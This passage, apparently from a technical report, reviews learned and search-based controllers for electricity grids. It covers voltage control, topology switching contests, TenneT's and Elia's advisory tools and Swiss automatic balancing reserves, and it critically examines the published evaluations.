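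Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, give the rewards as 100 if every voltage was within the band, −50 if any was outside it, and −100 if any was far outside. At the end of an attempt, the controller also received the average of its rewards. If each failed action earned −50, that average was 100 when the first action solved the problem, 25 when the second did and 0 when the third did, so training favoured quick solutions.

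Grid Mind was trained offline with a simulator that calculated the steady voltages following each action and ignored the transient behaviour in between. Such a simulator can reveal a bad target but not an oscillation. In the proposed design, Grid Mind would show operators each action with its expected result, and they would verify it before carrying it out. In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) envisaged the system as an operators' assistant in the medium term and the core of a "robot" that would operate the grid in the long term.

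In tests on 10,000 random conditions with line outages, the controller learned to correct most cases in fewer than two actions. Thayer and Overbye reproduced the test and found that it was easier than it appeared. Three generators in the standard 14-bus grid start with voltage targets above 1.05 per unit, so every case began with the voltage too high, and no load in the tested range made it too low. Without outages, their copy of the controller solved all 5,000 test cases using only 2 of its 3,125 actions. This is consistent with Ashby's law, because many different outcomes were acceptable. With outages, it solved 83.8 per cent, and when its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action until the attempt ended.

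Thayer and Overbye then made the cases harder, with wider variation in load and randomly chosen generators and targets. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that adjusts the generator electrically closest to the bus with the worst voltage. Among cases that began outside the band, the rule solved 40.8 per cent, the best learned controllers 36.2 per cent and random actions 16.5 per cent. Many of the remaining cases may have had no solution. No learned controller beat the rule on grids of 200 or 500 buses either. However, the rule used a map of the grid and its reactances, which the learned controllers did not have.

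### The prototype in the Jiangsu control centre

The Jiangsu prototype covered the high-voltage grid of the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. It used a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, which can choose any voltage target in a range instead of one from a list. Every five minutes the control centre's energy management system supplied a snapshot of the grid, and the controller returned a target for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. The controller had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit, avoid overloading lines and reduce losses by at least 0.5 per cent.

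For *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020), Diao, Shi and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. They report that the controller's actions were valid in 99.41 per cent of cases and reduced losses by an average of 3.64 per cent. The controller fully corrected the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them, and reduced them in the other five.

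The paper describes its results as numerical simulations, in which a power-flow program calculated the effect of each action, although its statement that the controller adjusts the generators' targets every five minutes suggests live control. A separate pilot of closed-loop control, in which learned commands would switch capacitors and coils in a small zone, was still under way. The prototype was therefore allowed to read live data and propose targets, but the published results do not show that any of its targets reached a generator.

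This matters for stability as well as for the savings. Each snapshot reflected what the existing controls and operators had done, not the learned controller's previous action. A test on separate snapshots therefore cannot show growing swings like those in the governor example, however many snapshots it includes.

Many of the test snapshots may also have appeared in the training data. The team made two extra copies of the dataset and shuffled them before using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. If three copies of each snapshot went into the shuffle, about 96 per cent of the test snapshots would have had an identical copy in the training set. The number of corrected violations is still plausible, because a later study by members of the same team found that most violations were easy to correct.

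*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from early 2020 in which a voltage or line was outside its limits. In the simulator, trying random targets solved all but 1.36 per cent of them, after about 12 attempts on average. The learned controller needed one attempt but left 2.2 per cent of the test cases unsolved. The researchers then trained a network without reinforcement learning, by having it copy random actions that had worked. This network solved slightly more cases than the learned controller and took much less time to train.

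Learning therefore replaced about a dozen simulated attempts with one. A dozen power-flow calculations should fit easily into a five-minute cycle, so the time saved probably matters little here, though it would be valuable if a decision had to be made within milliseconds. Faster calculation also does little for a controller that receives data every five minutes, since an event such as the final 78 seconds of losses in Spain could fall entirely between two snapshots.

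*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic* extended the approach to a provincial grid in East China. On about 3,000 test snapshots, the controller corrected every voltage violation within two attempts. A second version, also designed to reduce losses, cut them by about 1 per cent. The provincial control centre already had automatic voltage control, so the learned controller was correcting the violations that remained, a harder test than starting from an uncontrolled grid. However, the engineers again checked the results with power-flow software, and they did not compare the learned controller with another method of correcting the same violations.

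### What ISO New England's engineers wanted to know

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) organised their tests in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* around the concerns of grid operators. They used the 14-bus grid, an artificial 200-bus grid modelled on Illinois, and ISO New England's own model, which represents individual circuit breakers. The ISO New England model has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 breakers. Merging buses separated only by breakers reduced it to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches.

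Operators first wanted to know whether a controller trained on an inaccurate model would work on the real grid. Shi and colleagues trained controllers on models of the two smaller grids with errors in the lines' impedance, which combines resistance and reactance. One version had an 8 per cent error on a single line, another had a 20 per cent error on a single line, and a third had random errors of up to 20 per cent either way on every line. They tested the controllers on the exact model. Each experiment used 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases, and was repeated with five random seeds. The controllers still corrected voltages in close to the minimum number of actions, but the errors made them somewhat worse at reducing losses.

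Random errors are a mild test because they partly cancel out. Along a path of ten equal lines with independent errors spread evenly between −20 and +20 per cent, the total impedance would typically be wrong by less than 4 per cent. If someone had used the wrong temperature or conductor type for all ten lines, the total could be wrong by 20 per cent. The test grid was also a model, and the study did not repeat this experiment on the New England model.

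The second concern was topology, the pattern of connections between lines and buses. Shi and colleagues disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines of the 200-bus grid, one at a time, and used 20 selected outages of one or two elements in the New England model. They then tested the New England controller in 5,000 scenarios covering 10 outages absent from its training, and report that it corrected the voltages in one action every time. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but a grid with 3,400 branches has about 5.8 million possible pairs of branch failures. In the earlier New England test, some outages removed the voltage violation before the controller acted, which made those cases trivial. Topology can also change when a breaker opens inside a substation and splits a merged bus in two, which is a different kind of change from losing a line.

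The number of possible actions was a clearer limitation. A controller that chose from a list of 625 combinations learned more slowly and adapted less well than one that could choose any value. With five settings for each of the 49 generators on the 200-bus grid, the list would have about 10³⁴ entries. Continuous control avoids this list but needs more computation and more careful tuning. Exchanging data with the power-flow solver took up most of the training time, though training took only 18 to 25 minutes on the smaller grids.

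Operators also wanted few interventions, because each move wears a transformer's tap changer, the device that adjusts voltage in steps by changing the transformer's turns ratio. Without a reward for leaving equipment alone, one controller moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases and 16 of them in another 7,223. With a moderate reward, it never moved all 17. However, controllers trained with the same reward could still behave differently. At the strongest setting, one most often moved 5 tap changers, while two others most often moved 11 and 10.

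The results show that such controllers perform well on simulated versions of several problems that grid operators care about. The paper says this proves them suitable for real-world grid management, but it also names incomplete data, changes in the grid's behaviour over time and reliability during disturbances as obstacles to deployment. It leaves grids with extreme levels of renewable energy for future work.

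### Local controllers with a stability proof

Control theorists have tried to restrict learning to controllers that cannot destabilise the grid. Most of this work concerns distribution grids, the local networks that supply homes and businesses. Solar panels and batteries there connect through inverters, electronic devices that can adjust their reactive power quickly. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prove stability for a wide class of neural-network controllers. At each step, every inverter moves its reactive power part of the way towards the value its network recommends:

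*q*(next) = *q* + *ε*(*φ*(*v*) − *q*),  *v* = *v̂* + *Xq*

Here *q* and *v* list the reactive power and voltage at all buses, *φ* is the set of neural networks, and *ε* is the step size, between 0 and 1. The matrix *X* describes how reactive power at each bus affects the voltage at every bus, and *v̂* is what the voltages would be without the reactive power *q*.

The main condition is that *φ* is monotone. For any two sets of voltages *v* and *w*,

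(*φ*(*v*) − *φ*(*w*)) · (*v* − *w*) ≤ 0

If each inverter measures only its own voltage, the condition means that a higher voltage never makes it supply more reactive power. The plants in Spain in effect broke this condition, because the reactive power they absorbed depended on their active power output and not on the voltage. Inverters that exchange measurements have more freedom because the condition applies to their combined response.

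Let *v*\* be the voltages at which the loop would settle. The Lyapunov function is *D* = (*v* − *v*\*) · *X*⁻¹(*v* − *v*\*), a weighted squared distance from them. Write Δ*φ* for *φ*(*v*) − *φ*(*v*\*). After one step,

*D*(next) = (1 − *ε*)²*D* + 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) Δ*φ* · (*v* − *v*\*) + *ε*² Δ*φ* · *X*Δ*φ*

The first term is smaller than the old *D*. Monotonicity ensures that the second is never positive. The third is the danger, because it represents overshooting, but it is at most *ε*²*L*²‖*X*‖²*D*, where *L* is the steepest slope of *φ* and ‖*X*‖ measures the grid's strongest response. Adding the terms shows that *D* must fall if *ε* is below 1 and

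*ε* < 2/(1 + *L*²‖*X*‖²)

For a single inverter with *L*‖*X*‖ = 3, the theorem allows a step size of up to 0.2. If the inverter's network responds linearly, this loop behaves like the governor with fresh measurements and a gain of 4*ε*, so the true limit is 0.5. The gap between the two limits gives some protection against delay. With a step size of 0.2, the loop remains stable when its voltage measurements are one or two steps old, but becomes unstable when they are three steps old.

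The proof assumes that the grid is radial, meaning that its lines branch out from a substation without forming loops, and that its three phases are balanced. It also assumes that the substation's voltage stays constant and that active power doesn't change while the controllers settle. Because the equation for *v* is a linear approximation, the proof covers every starting point only for the approximate grid. It guarantees stability under the actual power-flow equations only near the settled state. Yuan and colleagues leave the size of that region of attraction for future work.

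They build the controllers from input convex neural networks, whose structure guarantees the monotonicity condition regardless of the parameter values learned in training. They train the controllers to copy the solutions to an optimisation problem that would take too much communication and computation to solve in real time. In simulations of the University of California, San Diego microgrid using campus data, controllers that could exchange measurements performed better.

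The same kind of restriction works with reinforcement learning. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) limit how steeply each local controller can respond and prove that deviations then shrink exponentially. Their method trains the controllers without a model of the grid. Later papers on local controllers include *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) and *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026).

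Penalties during training are a weaker safeguard than a restriction on the controller's structure. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for learned grid control, compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with PPO-Lagrangian, a version that adjusts a penalty for breaking limits. In simulations of a distribution grid, a bus was outside the voltage band about once in 3,000 steps with PPO, once in 58 steps with PPO-Lagrangian, and once in five steps without control. The test conditions were like those in training, so the results do not show which controller would cope better with different conditions.

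### How far the proof would help New England

The New England transmission grid contains loops, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. On a radial grid, the theorem would deal well with one of the operators' concerns, because monotonicity does not depend on the impedances. They affect only the limit on the step size. If every reactance in the single-inverter example were 20 per cent higher than the engineer assumed, the limit would fall from 0.2 to 0.14. As in the governor loop, a trustworthy bound on the error is enough to keep the proof, because the engineer can use it to choose a smaller step.

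When the grid's topology changes, *X* becomes a different matrix. The same controllers remain stable if the new grid is still radial and the step size is small enough for it. But the voltages settle at different values, and the proof doesn't cover a grid that switches again before they settle. The requirement of constant active power would also have failed in Spain, where plants disconnected faster than a slow controller could respond.

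The proof also does not guarantee that the voltages settle inside the band. A controller that always keeps reactive power at zero satisfies the monotonicity condition, so its voltages are stable, but they may be outside the band. Training cannot help if the inverters have too little reactive power to correct a voltage, just as no choice of generator targets seemed to solve about 1 per cent of the Jiangsu cases. The theorem also relies on continuous adjustments that can be made as small as necessary, whereas tap changers move in steps and operators want to move them rarely.

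## Choosing how a transmission grid is connected

Grid Mind and similar voltage controllers adjust generators but don't change the grid's layout. Operators can change it by switching lines on or off and by regrouping the connections inside substations. This can relieve an overloaded line without paying any power station to change its output. Operators mostly make simple changes, because a grid has far more possible layouts than anyone can check by hand, and a poor choice can cause a blackout. Since 2019, researchers have competed to build programs that choose the layout automatically. Simulating actions before taking them accounts for much of the best programs' success. These programs have run only on simulated grids, but related ones advise operators in real control rooms.

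### Line limits and the N-1 rule

A transmission line heats up as it carries more current, so each line has a thermal limit. Power divides among all the paths according to their reactance, so operators cannot simply send it down the line of their choice.

In a loop of three buses joined by three equal lines, a power station at bus 1 might supply 90 MW to a city at bus 3. The direct line has half the reactance of the route through bus 2, so it carries twice as much power, 60 MW compared with 30 MW. If each line has a limit of 70 MW, none is overloaded. But if the direct line fails, all 90 MW flows through bus 2, and both remaining lines are 20 MW over their limits.

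Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. The loop breaks the rule at 90 MW and satisfies it at 70 MW or less. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, measure how far a grid is from satisfying it. For each line they take the highest flow that any single failure would cause, and add up the excesses:

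overload = Σ max(0, highest flow after a failure − limit)

Each line in the loop could end up carrying 90 MW, so the sum is 3 × 20 = 60 MW, even though no line is overloaded now.

Engineers speed up these checks with sensitivities from a linear approximation that ignores reactive power, voltage changes and losses. A power-transfer distribution factor (PTDF) is the change in a line's flow when 1 MW enters the grid at a given bus and leaves at a fixed reference bus. With bus 3 as the reference, the direct line's factor is 2/3 for bus 1 and 1/3 for bus 2. A line-outage distribution factor (LODF) is the share of a failed line's flow that moves to another line. If line *e* runs from bus *i* to bus *j*, its factor for line *m* is

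LODF(*m*, *e*) = (PTDF(*m*, *i*) − PTDF(*m*, *j*)) / (1 − PTDF(*e*, *i*) + PTDF(*e*, *j*))

If the direct line fails, the factor for the line from bus 1 to bus 2 is (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1, so that line's predicted flow is 30 + 1 × 60 = 90 MW, as before. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's system operator, reports that the linear approximation is typically within 1 to 2 per cent of a full calculation, but that errors can reach about 25 per cent.

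In the simulator that most researchers in this field use, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three consecutive five-minute steps, and immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. After the direct line fails, the other two carry 129 per cent of their limits. If nobody acts, they disconnect too, and the city loses its supply. On a larger grid, the flow from each disconnected line moves to its neighbours, which may then disconnect as well, a sequence called a cascade.

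### Relieving a line by switching

Operators usually relieve congestion by redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Suppose the other two lines can carry 100 MW each but the direct line can carry only 50 MW, so it is 10 MW over its limit. Moving generation from bus 1 to bus 2 lowers the direct line's flow by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the amount moved, so operators have to move 30 MW. Alternatively, they can open the direct line at no cost and send all 90 MW through the other two, within their limits. But the city then depends on a single route, and the failure of either remaining line would black it out.

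Operators can also switch connections inside a substation, which often has two busbars (conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect) and a coupler that joins them. Suppose two generators of 60 MW each feed a substation, and two lines run from it to the same city, one with twice the reactance of the other. With the coupler closed, the lower-reactance line carries 80 MW and the other carries 40 MW. If each line has a limit of 70 MW, the lower-reactance line is overloaded. Opening the coupler leaves one generator and one line on each busbar, so each line carries 60 MW. This removes the overload without changing any generator's output or taking a line out of service, although a line failure would now cut off a generator.

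The potential savings are large. Westerbeck and colleagues put the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024. Choosing a layout is difficult because there are so many. A substation with ten connections has up to 512 ways to divide them between two busbars, and two such substations have up to 262,144 combinations. For a contest grid with 186 lines, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper bound of 2⁵³² layouts, or about 10¹⁶⁰.

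### The contests

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) was a series of contests held every year from 2019 to 2023. Entrants wrote programs, called agents, to operate a power grid in the open-source simulator Grid2Op. At each five-minute step, the agent received the state of the grid and could act. Demand, wind and sunshine changed, lines failed, and a blackout ended the run early.

Even the first winners combined reinforcement learning with other methods. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes how entrants in 2019 removed duplicate actions and simulated the most promising ones before choosing. One winner also let its agent act only when a line's loading passed a warning threshold, and every later solution has used such a threshold. The threshold addresses a common failure in training. Learned agents often settle on doing nothing because the default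 layout is mostly satisfactory and better ones are rare, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

Later agents relied more on search. One of the winning agents in 2020 used an evolutionary method to choose from a restricted set of actions. An agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, came third in 2021 and first in 2022. Expert systems without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places. The 2023 winner again used a policy learned with PPO, but added hand-written rules around it. Researchers still test new agents on these grids. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for example, tests one guided by a physics-based prior.

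### Tree search on a 14-bus grid

Zetto and colleagues studied which parts of the AlphaZero approach help, using the 14-bus grid from the first contest. Their agent waits until a line reaches 98 per cent of its limit and then runs up to 250 simulations. Each simulation starts from the present state of the grid, follows a chain of actions already in the search tree, and adds one new state at the end. At every branch it takes the action with the highest value of

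*Q* + *cP*√*M* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average reward after that action, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *M* is the total number of tries for all actions at that branch. *P* is a neural network's prior estimate that the action is good, and *c* sets how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* = 1 and the search has tried action A nine times, with an average reward of 0.6 and a prior of 0.2. It has tried action B once, with a reward of 0.5 and a prior of 0.5. A scores 0.66 and B scores 1.29, so the search tries B next. When the search ends, the agent takes the action whose branch kept the grid running longest, and the network trains on that choice.

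The runs lasted up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. The table gives the average share of those steps that each agent survived.

| Agent | Steps survived (per cent) |
|---|---|
| DQN, which estimates the value of each action | 1.1 |
| No action | 10.5 |
| PPO, changing generation | 20.7 |
| PPO, switching | 40.3 |
| PPO, switching, trained in stages | 51.2 |
| Best PPO agent | 91.80 |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.83 |
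| Tree search, survival reward | 98.43 |

With its original reward, tree search was barely better than the best PPO agent. Most of its lead came from a simpler survival reward, which gave 1 for every step in which the grid kept running and 0 otherwise. With a composite reward that also counted costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the normal layout, tree search reached only 56 per cent. The comparison does not include PPO with the survival reward, so it cannot separate the benefit of search from that of the reward. Tree search also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the best PPO agent. The figures are peaks reached during training, which may overstate the results of agents whose performance fluctuates.

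Learned guidance added little to the search. A search without a learned prior or a learned estimate of each state's value survived 7,220 steps on average, compared with 7,250 for one with a learned prior and a hand-written value estimate. A third version, which also learned the value estimate, performed similarly but ran so slowly that Zetto and colleagues found it unattractive. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

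That may be true, but the 14-bus grid is a weak test of it. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) trained PPO on the same grid with a compact map that has one node for each active busbar. The agent survived 99.3 per cent of steps without a tree search. The study used its own test scenarios and set of actions, so its figure is not directly comparable with 98.43, but it shows that 91.80 is not the limit for PPO. The agent still failed to complete 3.3 per cent of its runs. The share of steps survived understates such failures, because a run that ends late adds nearly as many steps as a complete one.

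Very simple rules also do well on this grid. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to copy a PPO agent. The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the PPO agent and 3 for doing nothing. A single rule, which always recommends the same change at one substation, covered 90 per cent of the stressed situations in the training data. Thayer and Overbye had found similar results for voltage control on a 14-bus grid.

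### A controller that simulates before it acts

On a larger grid, a controller has more possible actions to search. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for a 2026 successor to the contests. The simulated grid has 118 buses and 186 lines, each run lasts a week, and an opponent disconnects lines without warning. The controller can switch lines and substations, change generation, use storage, and curtail wind and solar power, and it chooses among these actions without a learned rule.

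When the forecast shows a serious overload, the controller takes candidate actions from a library of 907 substation layouts that relieved stress in earlier simulations. It adds some new layouts near the overload, up to three line openings ranked with LODFs, and changes in generation and storage from optimisation programs that use the linear approximation. It then applies rollout with "do nothing" as the standing rule, simulating each candidate for ten minutes with full power-flow equations and assuming no further action.

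The main part of the cost of a simulated state is

−Σ (spare capacity)² + 200 Σ (overload)²

with both quantities expressed as fractions of a line's limit. A line at 90 per cent contributes −0.01, and a line at 110 per cent contributes 2. The overload penalty rises up to fourfold as a line approaches automatic disconnection. The controller takes the cheapest candidate and adds actions from other regions if they lower the cost further. Because ten minutes is a short horizon, separate rules prepare for scheduled outages up to an hour ahead and check whether an overloaded grid would survive for 40 minutes.

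In the final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within a five-minute step. To find out which parts mattered, the team removed one part at a time and reran the controller on the same 764 scenarios.

| Version | Scenarios completed, of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, an existing optimisation program | 631 |
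| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without the team's own optimisation program | 682 |
| Without the 40-minute check | 688 |
| Without new layouts near the overload | 689 |
| Without preparation for scheduled outages | 689 |
| Without preserving room to reduce generation | 697 |
| Without securing the grid against scheduled outages in the optimisation | 700 |
| Without line openings ranked by LODF | 702 |
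| No action | 152 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |

Krame Kadurha and colleagues count six parts as helpful at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Correcting for nine comparisons with a stricter threshold of 0.05/9 would leave three: the two optimisation programs and the preparation for scheduled outages. OptimCVXPY did worse by itself than no action, mostly because it proposed impossible changes in generation, yet removing it from the controller hurt performance the most. The controller checks OptimCVXPY's proposals in simulation before they take effect. This resembles runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks an unreliable component, though nobody has proved that this monitor keeps the grid safe.

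The team had also tried machine learning. A neural network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable improvement, and a policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team also trained classifiers to rank candidates by whether the grid would survive for the next 3 to 17 hours. Their area under the curve was 0.57 to 0.61, meaning that, given one candidate that led to survival and one that led to failure, a classifier ranked the survivor higher 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Random attacks during those hours may partly explain the difficulty, because they make survival partly unpredictable. Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models, inputs and labels they tried.

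Rollout depends on its model, and the contest's model is very good. The controller's simulations follow the same overload rules as the grid it controls and omit only the attacks and forecast errors. A real grid would add wrong line data and faulty measurements. The project had a minor problem of this kind when a software mismatch on the contest platform left the controller using sensitivities for the grid's original layout, even after the controller had changed it. The full simulation of each candidate used the current layout, which should have limited the harm.

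### Avoiding attacks by holding lines open

The simulated opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions. In each region, it plans an attack about every 32 hours and favours heavily loaded lines, but it abandons the attack if any attackable line there is already out of service. The controller exploits this rule by keeping one attackable line disconnected in each region when the grid is not too heavily loaded.

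Over the 764 scenarios, the controller faced 62 attacks with this policy and 2,378 without it. The policy improved scenario completion much less, because open lines also weaken the grid. The controller completed 60 scenarios only with the policy and 33 only without it.

The second version no longer opened lines to prevent attacks, but it kept part of the advantage because it still avoided reconnecting a line if that was the only one out in its region's list. At one attack every 32 hours, each region would have had about five attacks a week, but 2,378 attacks over 764 weeks and three regions come to about one per region per week. Presumably the first attack in a region often took out a line that the controller then left open, which prevented more attacks. The 679 completed scenarios therefore do not show how well the controller would cope with attacks at the full rate.

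The same rule made reconnecting lines harmful, although on a real grid reconnecting a sound line usually restores redundancy. A simple policy that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, compared with 152 for taking no action, and faced nearly three times as many attacks.

A real attacker need not follow the contest's rule, and storm damage certainly would not fit it. In the three-bus loop, holding the direct line open would let an attacker black out the city by cutting either of the other two lines. The team avoided such extreme cases by choosing lines whose removal keeps the grid connected and leaves no other attackable line as the only link between two parts. However, Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker who can pick another target could still exploit the lost redundancy, and they propose testing against attackers who adapt.

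### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a search program called GridOptions to advise its operators. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid where solar parks have strained capacity. Operators use it in the evening to plan the next day.

The program first uses the linear approximation to calculate the line flows for every permitted layout, at every time of day and after each possible single failure. It keeps a set of layouts that stay within limits for long periods. It then builds a graph in which each point is a layout at a particular time, and assigns each move to another layout a penalty for the switching and the resulting line loading. The path from morning to night with the lowest total penalty is a plan for the day. The program repeats this with different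 weights on the penalties, selects 20 to 30 varied plans, and checks them with full power-flow calculations.

None of these steps uses a learned policy, although LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation, lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion. To exclude risky layouts, the program also requires each busbar to keep at least two lines or transformers, so it would reject the substation split in the earlier example.

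Generating new plans every day was impractical because the calculations took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore gave the operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which its engineers review with them perhaps once a month. The program recalculates the effects of these plans for each day's forecast. In Ashby's terms, the operators gave up some variety in their responses so that they could understand the ones they used.

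Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. A line forecast to reach 115 per cent of its limit would then reach 92 to 104 per cent, so it could still be overloaded. These reductions are calculated, and they do not report how often operators carried out a plan, how the measured flows compared with the forecast, or how much redispatch TenneT avoided.

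A faster program from the Belgian and German grid company Elia Group may make fresh plans practical. It changes layouts at random, keeps the better ones and changes those again, testing tens of thousands per second on graphics processors. Westerbeck and colleagues say it finishes within 15 minutes, including full power-flow checks on the best candidates. That leaves time for review, since searching for layouts by hand takes about 45 minutes in Germany and under 30 in Belgium. Planners at two European operators were evaluating the program in May 2026. It does not check short circuits or dynamic stability, which the operators must study separately if necessary.

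Some of the rules for such programs come from operators. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026), staff of Elia and TenneT showed operators proposed layouts, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into constraints. This is a good way to find unwritten requirements, but it can also build operators' habits into the program and exclude safe and useful layouts.

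### Trials with operators and the state of the industry

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic, supported the test. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours and a plan to relieve them. All eight finished, four without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69.

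Three operators also rated the program's usability at 92 and its workload at zero, the best possible score. But the researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results in the first part. The test also included no cases in which the program gave poor advice or the operators had a heavy workload. The test shows that operators can find and read the advice. It would take a different experiment to find out whether they would notice a bad plan, or make better decisions with the program than without it.

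NESO's review covers the industry more widely, using interviews with six vendors and nine grid operators as well as published material. NESO counted 13 operators that use some form of automated layout search, mostly for planning, but found none that had fully built it into their control systems. No product could handle thermal, voltage and stability limits together automatically, accurately and at scale. The best evidence of savings comes from a North American advisory tool that reportedly cut congestion costs by $100 million, but NESO doesn't give a time period or baseline for that figure.

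NESO estimates that considering two or three switching actions together could save a further 1 to 3 per cent of balancing costs in Britain, or at most about £75 million a year. University studies suggest savings of up to 50 per cent, but these would require more simultaneous actions than operators could carry out. NESO's proposed programme would deliver a tool for thermal limits by March 2028 and a complete one by 2036.

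AI4REALNET goes further, aiming for people and AI to learn from each other and eventually for full control by AI. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official account of its work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios but gives no results from operator trials. The project has since combined its agents, failure predictors and operator interface in an assistant called AINETUS, which LF Energy now hosts as open-source software, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Bessa's *AINETUS* shows the assistant connected to Grid2Op and describes a plan to integrate its parts on a virtual machine at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026.

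None of these projects reports a live test in which a program switched a transmission grid without human approval. With GridOptions, TenneT has reached roughly the stage the Yokkaichi chemical plant was at when operators entered the AI's recommended valve positions themselves. The plant could then let the AI control the valves in a trial, with staff ready to take over. A comparable trial would be harder to arrange on a grid, because a single wrong switching action can start a cascade before anyone can reverse it.

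## Automatic balancing in Switzerland and a simulation of many AI operators

In 2025 Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, let a learned system called the Optimizer Autopilot act on the grid without human approval. TenneT has not taken this step with its advisory tool for switching. The Optimizer Autopilot orders power stations to produce more or less when supply and demand drift apart. It does not switch lines, and its mistakes are easier to correct than a wrong switching action because two faster control loops respond to them within minutes.

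### Three loops around 50 hertz

The generators of continental Europe turn in step, so a shortage of power anywhere slows all of them and lowers the frequency across the continent. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* describes three kinds of reserve that respond one after another. Primary reserves act within 30 seconds. Power stations in every country measure the frequency themselves and change their output in proportion to its deviation from 50 Hz. Secondary reserves follow within about five minutes, after the grid operator of the area with the shortage automatically signals its power stations. Tertiary reserves, which operators traditionally activated by hand, act within 15 minutes and free the secondary reserves for the next failure.

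Primary control stops the fall in frequency but cannot bring it back to 50 Hz, because the extra output lasts only as long as the deviation does. Secondary control removes the deviation. The frequency is the same everywhere, though, so it does not show which country is short of power. Each area therefore calculates its area control error:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *K*(*f* − 50)

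Here *f* is the frequency, and *K* is the number of megawatts that the area's primary reserves supply per hertz of deviation.

For 2026, continental Europe holds 3,450 MW of primary reserves, including 80 MW in Switzerland. These reserves reach full output at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, so they supply 17,250 MW per hertz in total and 400 MW per hertz in Switzerland. Suppose a Swiss power station producing 690 MW fails. If we ignore the small drop in demand at lower frequency, the frequency settles 690/17,250 = 0.04 Hz too low. Swiss primary reserves supply 16 MW of the missing power, and the other 674 MW flows in from abroad. The Swiss area control error is −674 + 400 × (−0.04) = −690 MW, which equals the power lost. In a neighbouring country with a *K* of 3,000, exports rise by 120 MW and the frequency term is −120 MW, so the error is zero and the country's secondary control does not respond.

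Primeo Energie (2026), a Swiss electricity supplier, puts the country's secondary reserves at about 280 MW and its tertiary reserves at about 500 MW. In the example, tertiary reserves would have to supply at least 410 MW.

Each loop is much slower than the one before it, so the faster loop has largely settled by the time the slower one acts. Two loops of similar speed could each correct the whole shortage and together create a surplus.

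### From a little-used adviser to automatic activation

The autopilot works mainly at the tertiary level. A machine-learning model forecasts the country's imbalance, and an optimisation program chooses the cheapest mix of reserves to cover it. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company uses tertiary reserves first and keeps secondary reserves for critical situations. The autopilot's method is called feedforward control, which corrects a predicted disturbance before its effect appears in the measurements. It suits reserves that take up to 15 minutes to respond, but it needs a feedback loop to correct forecast errors.

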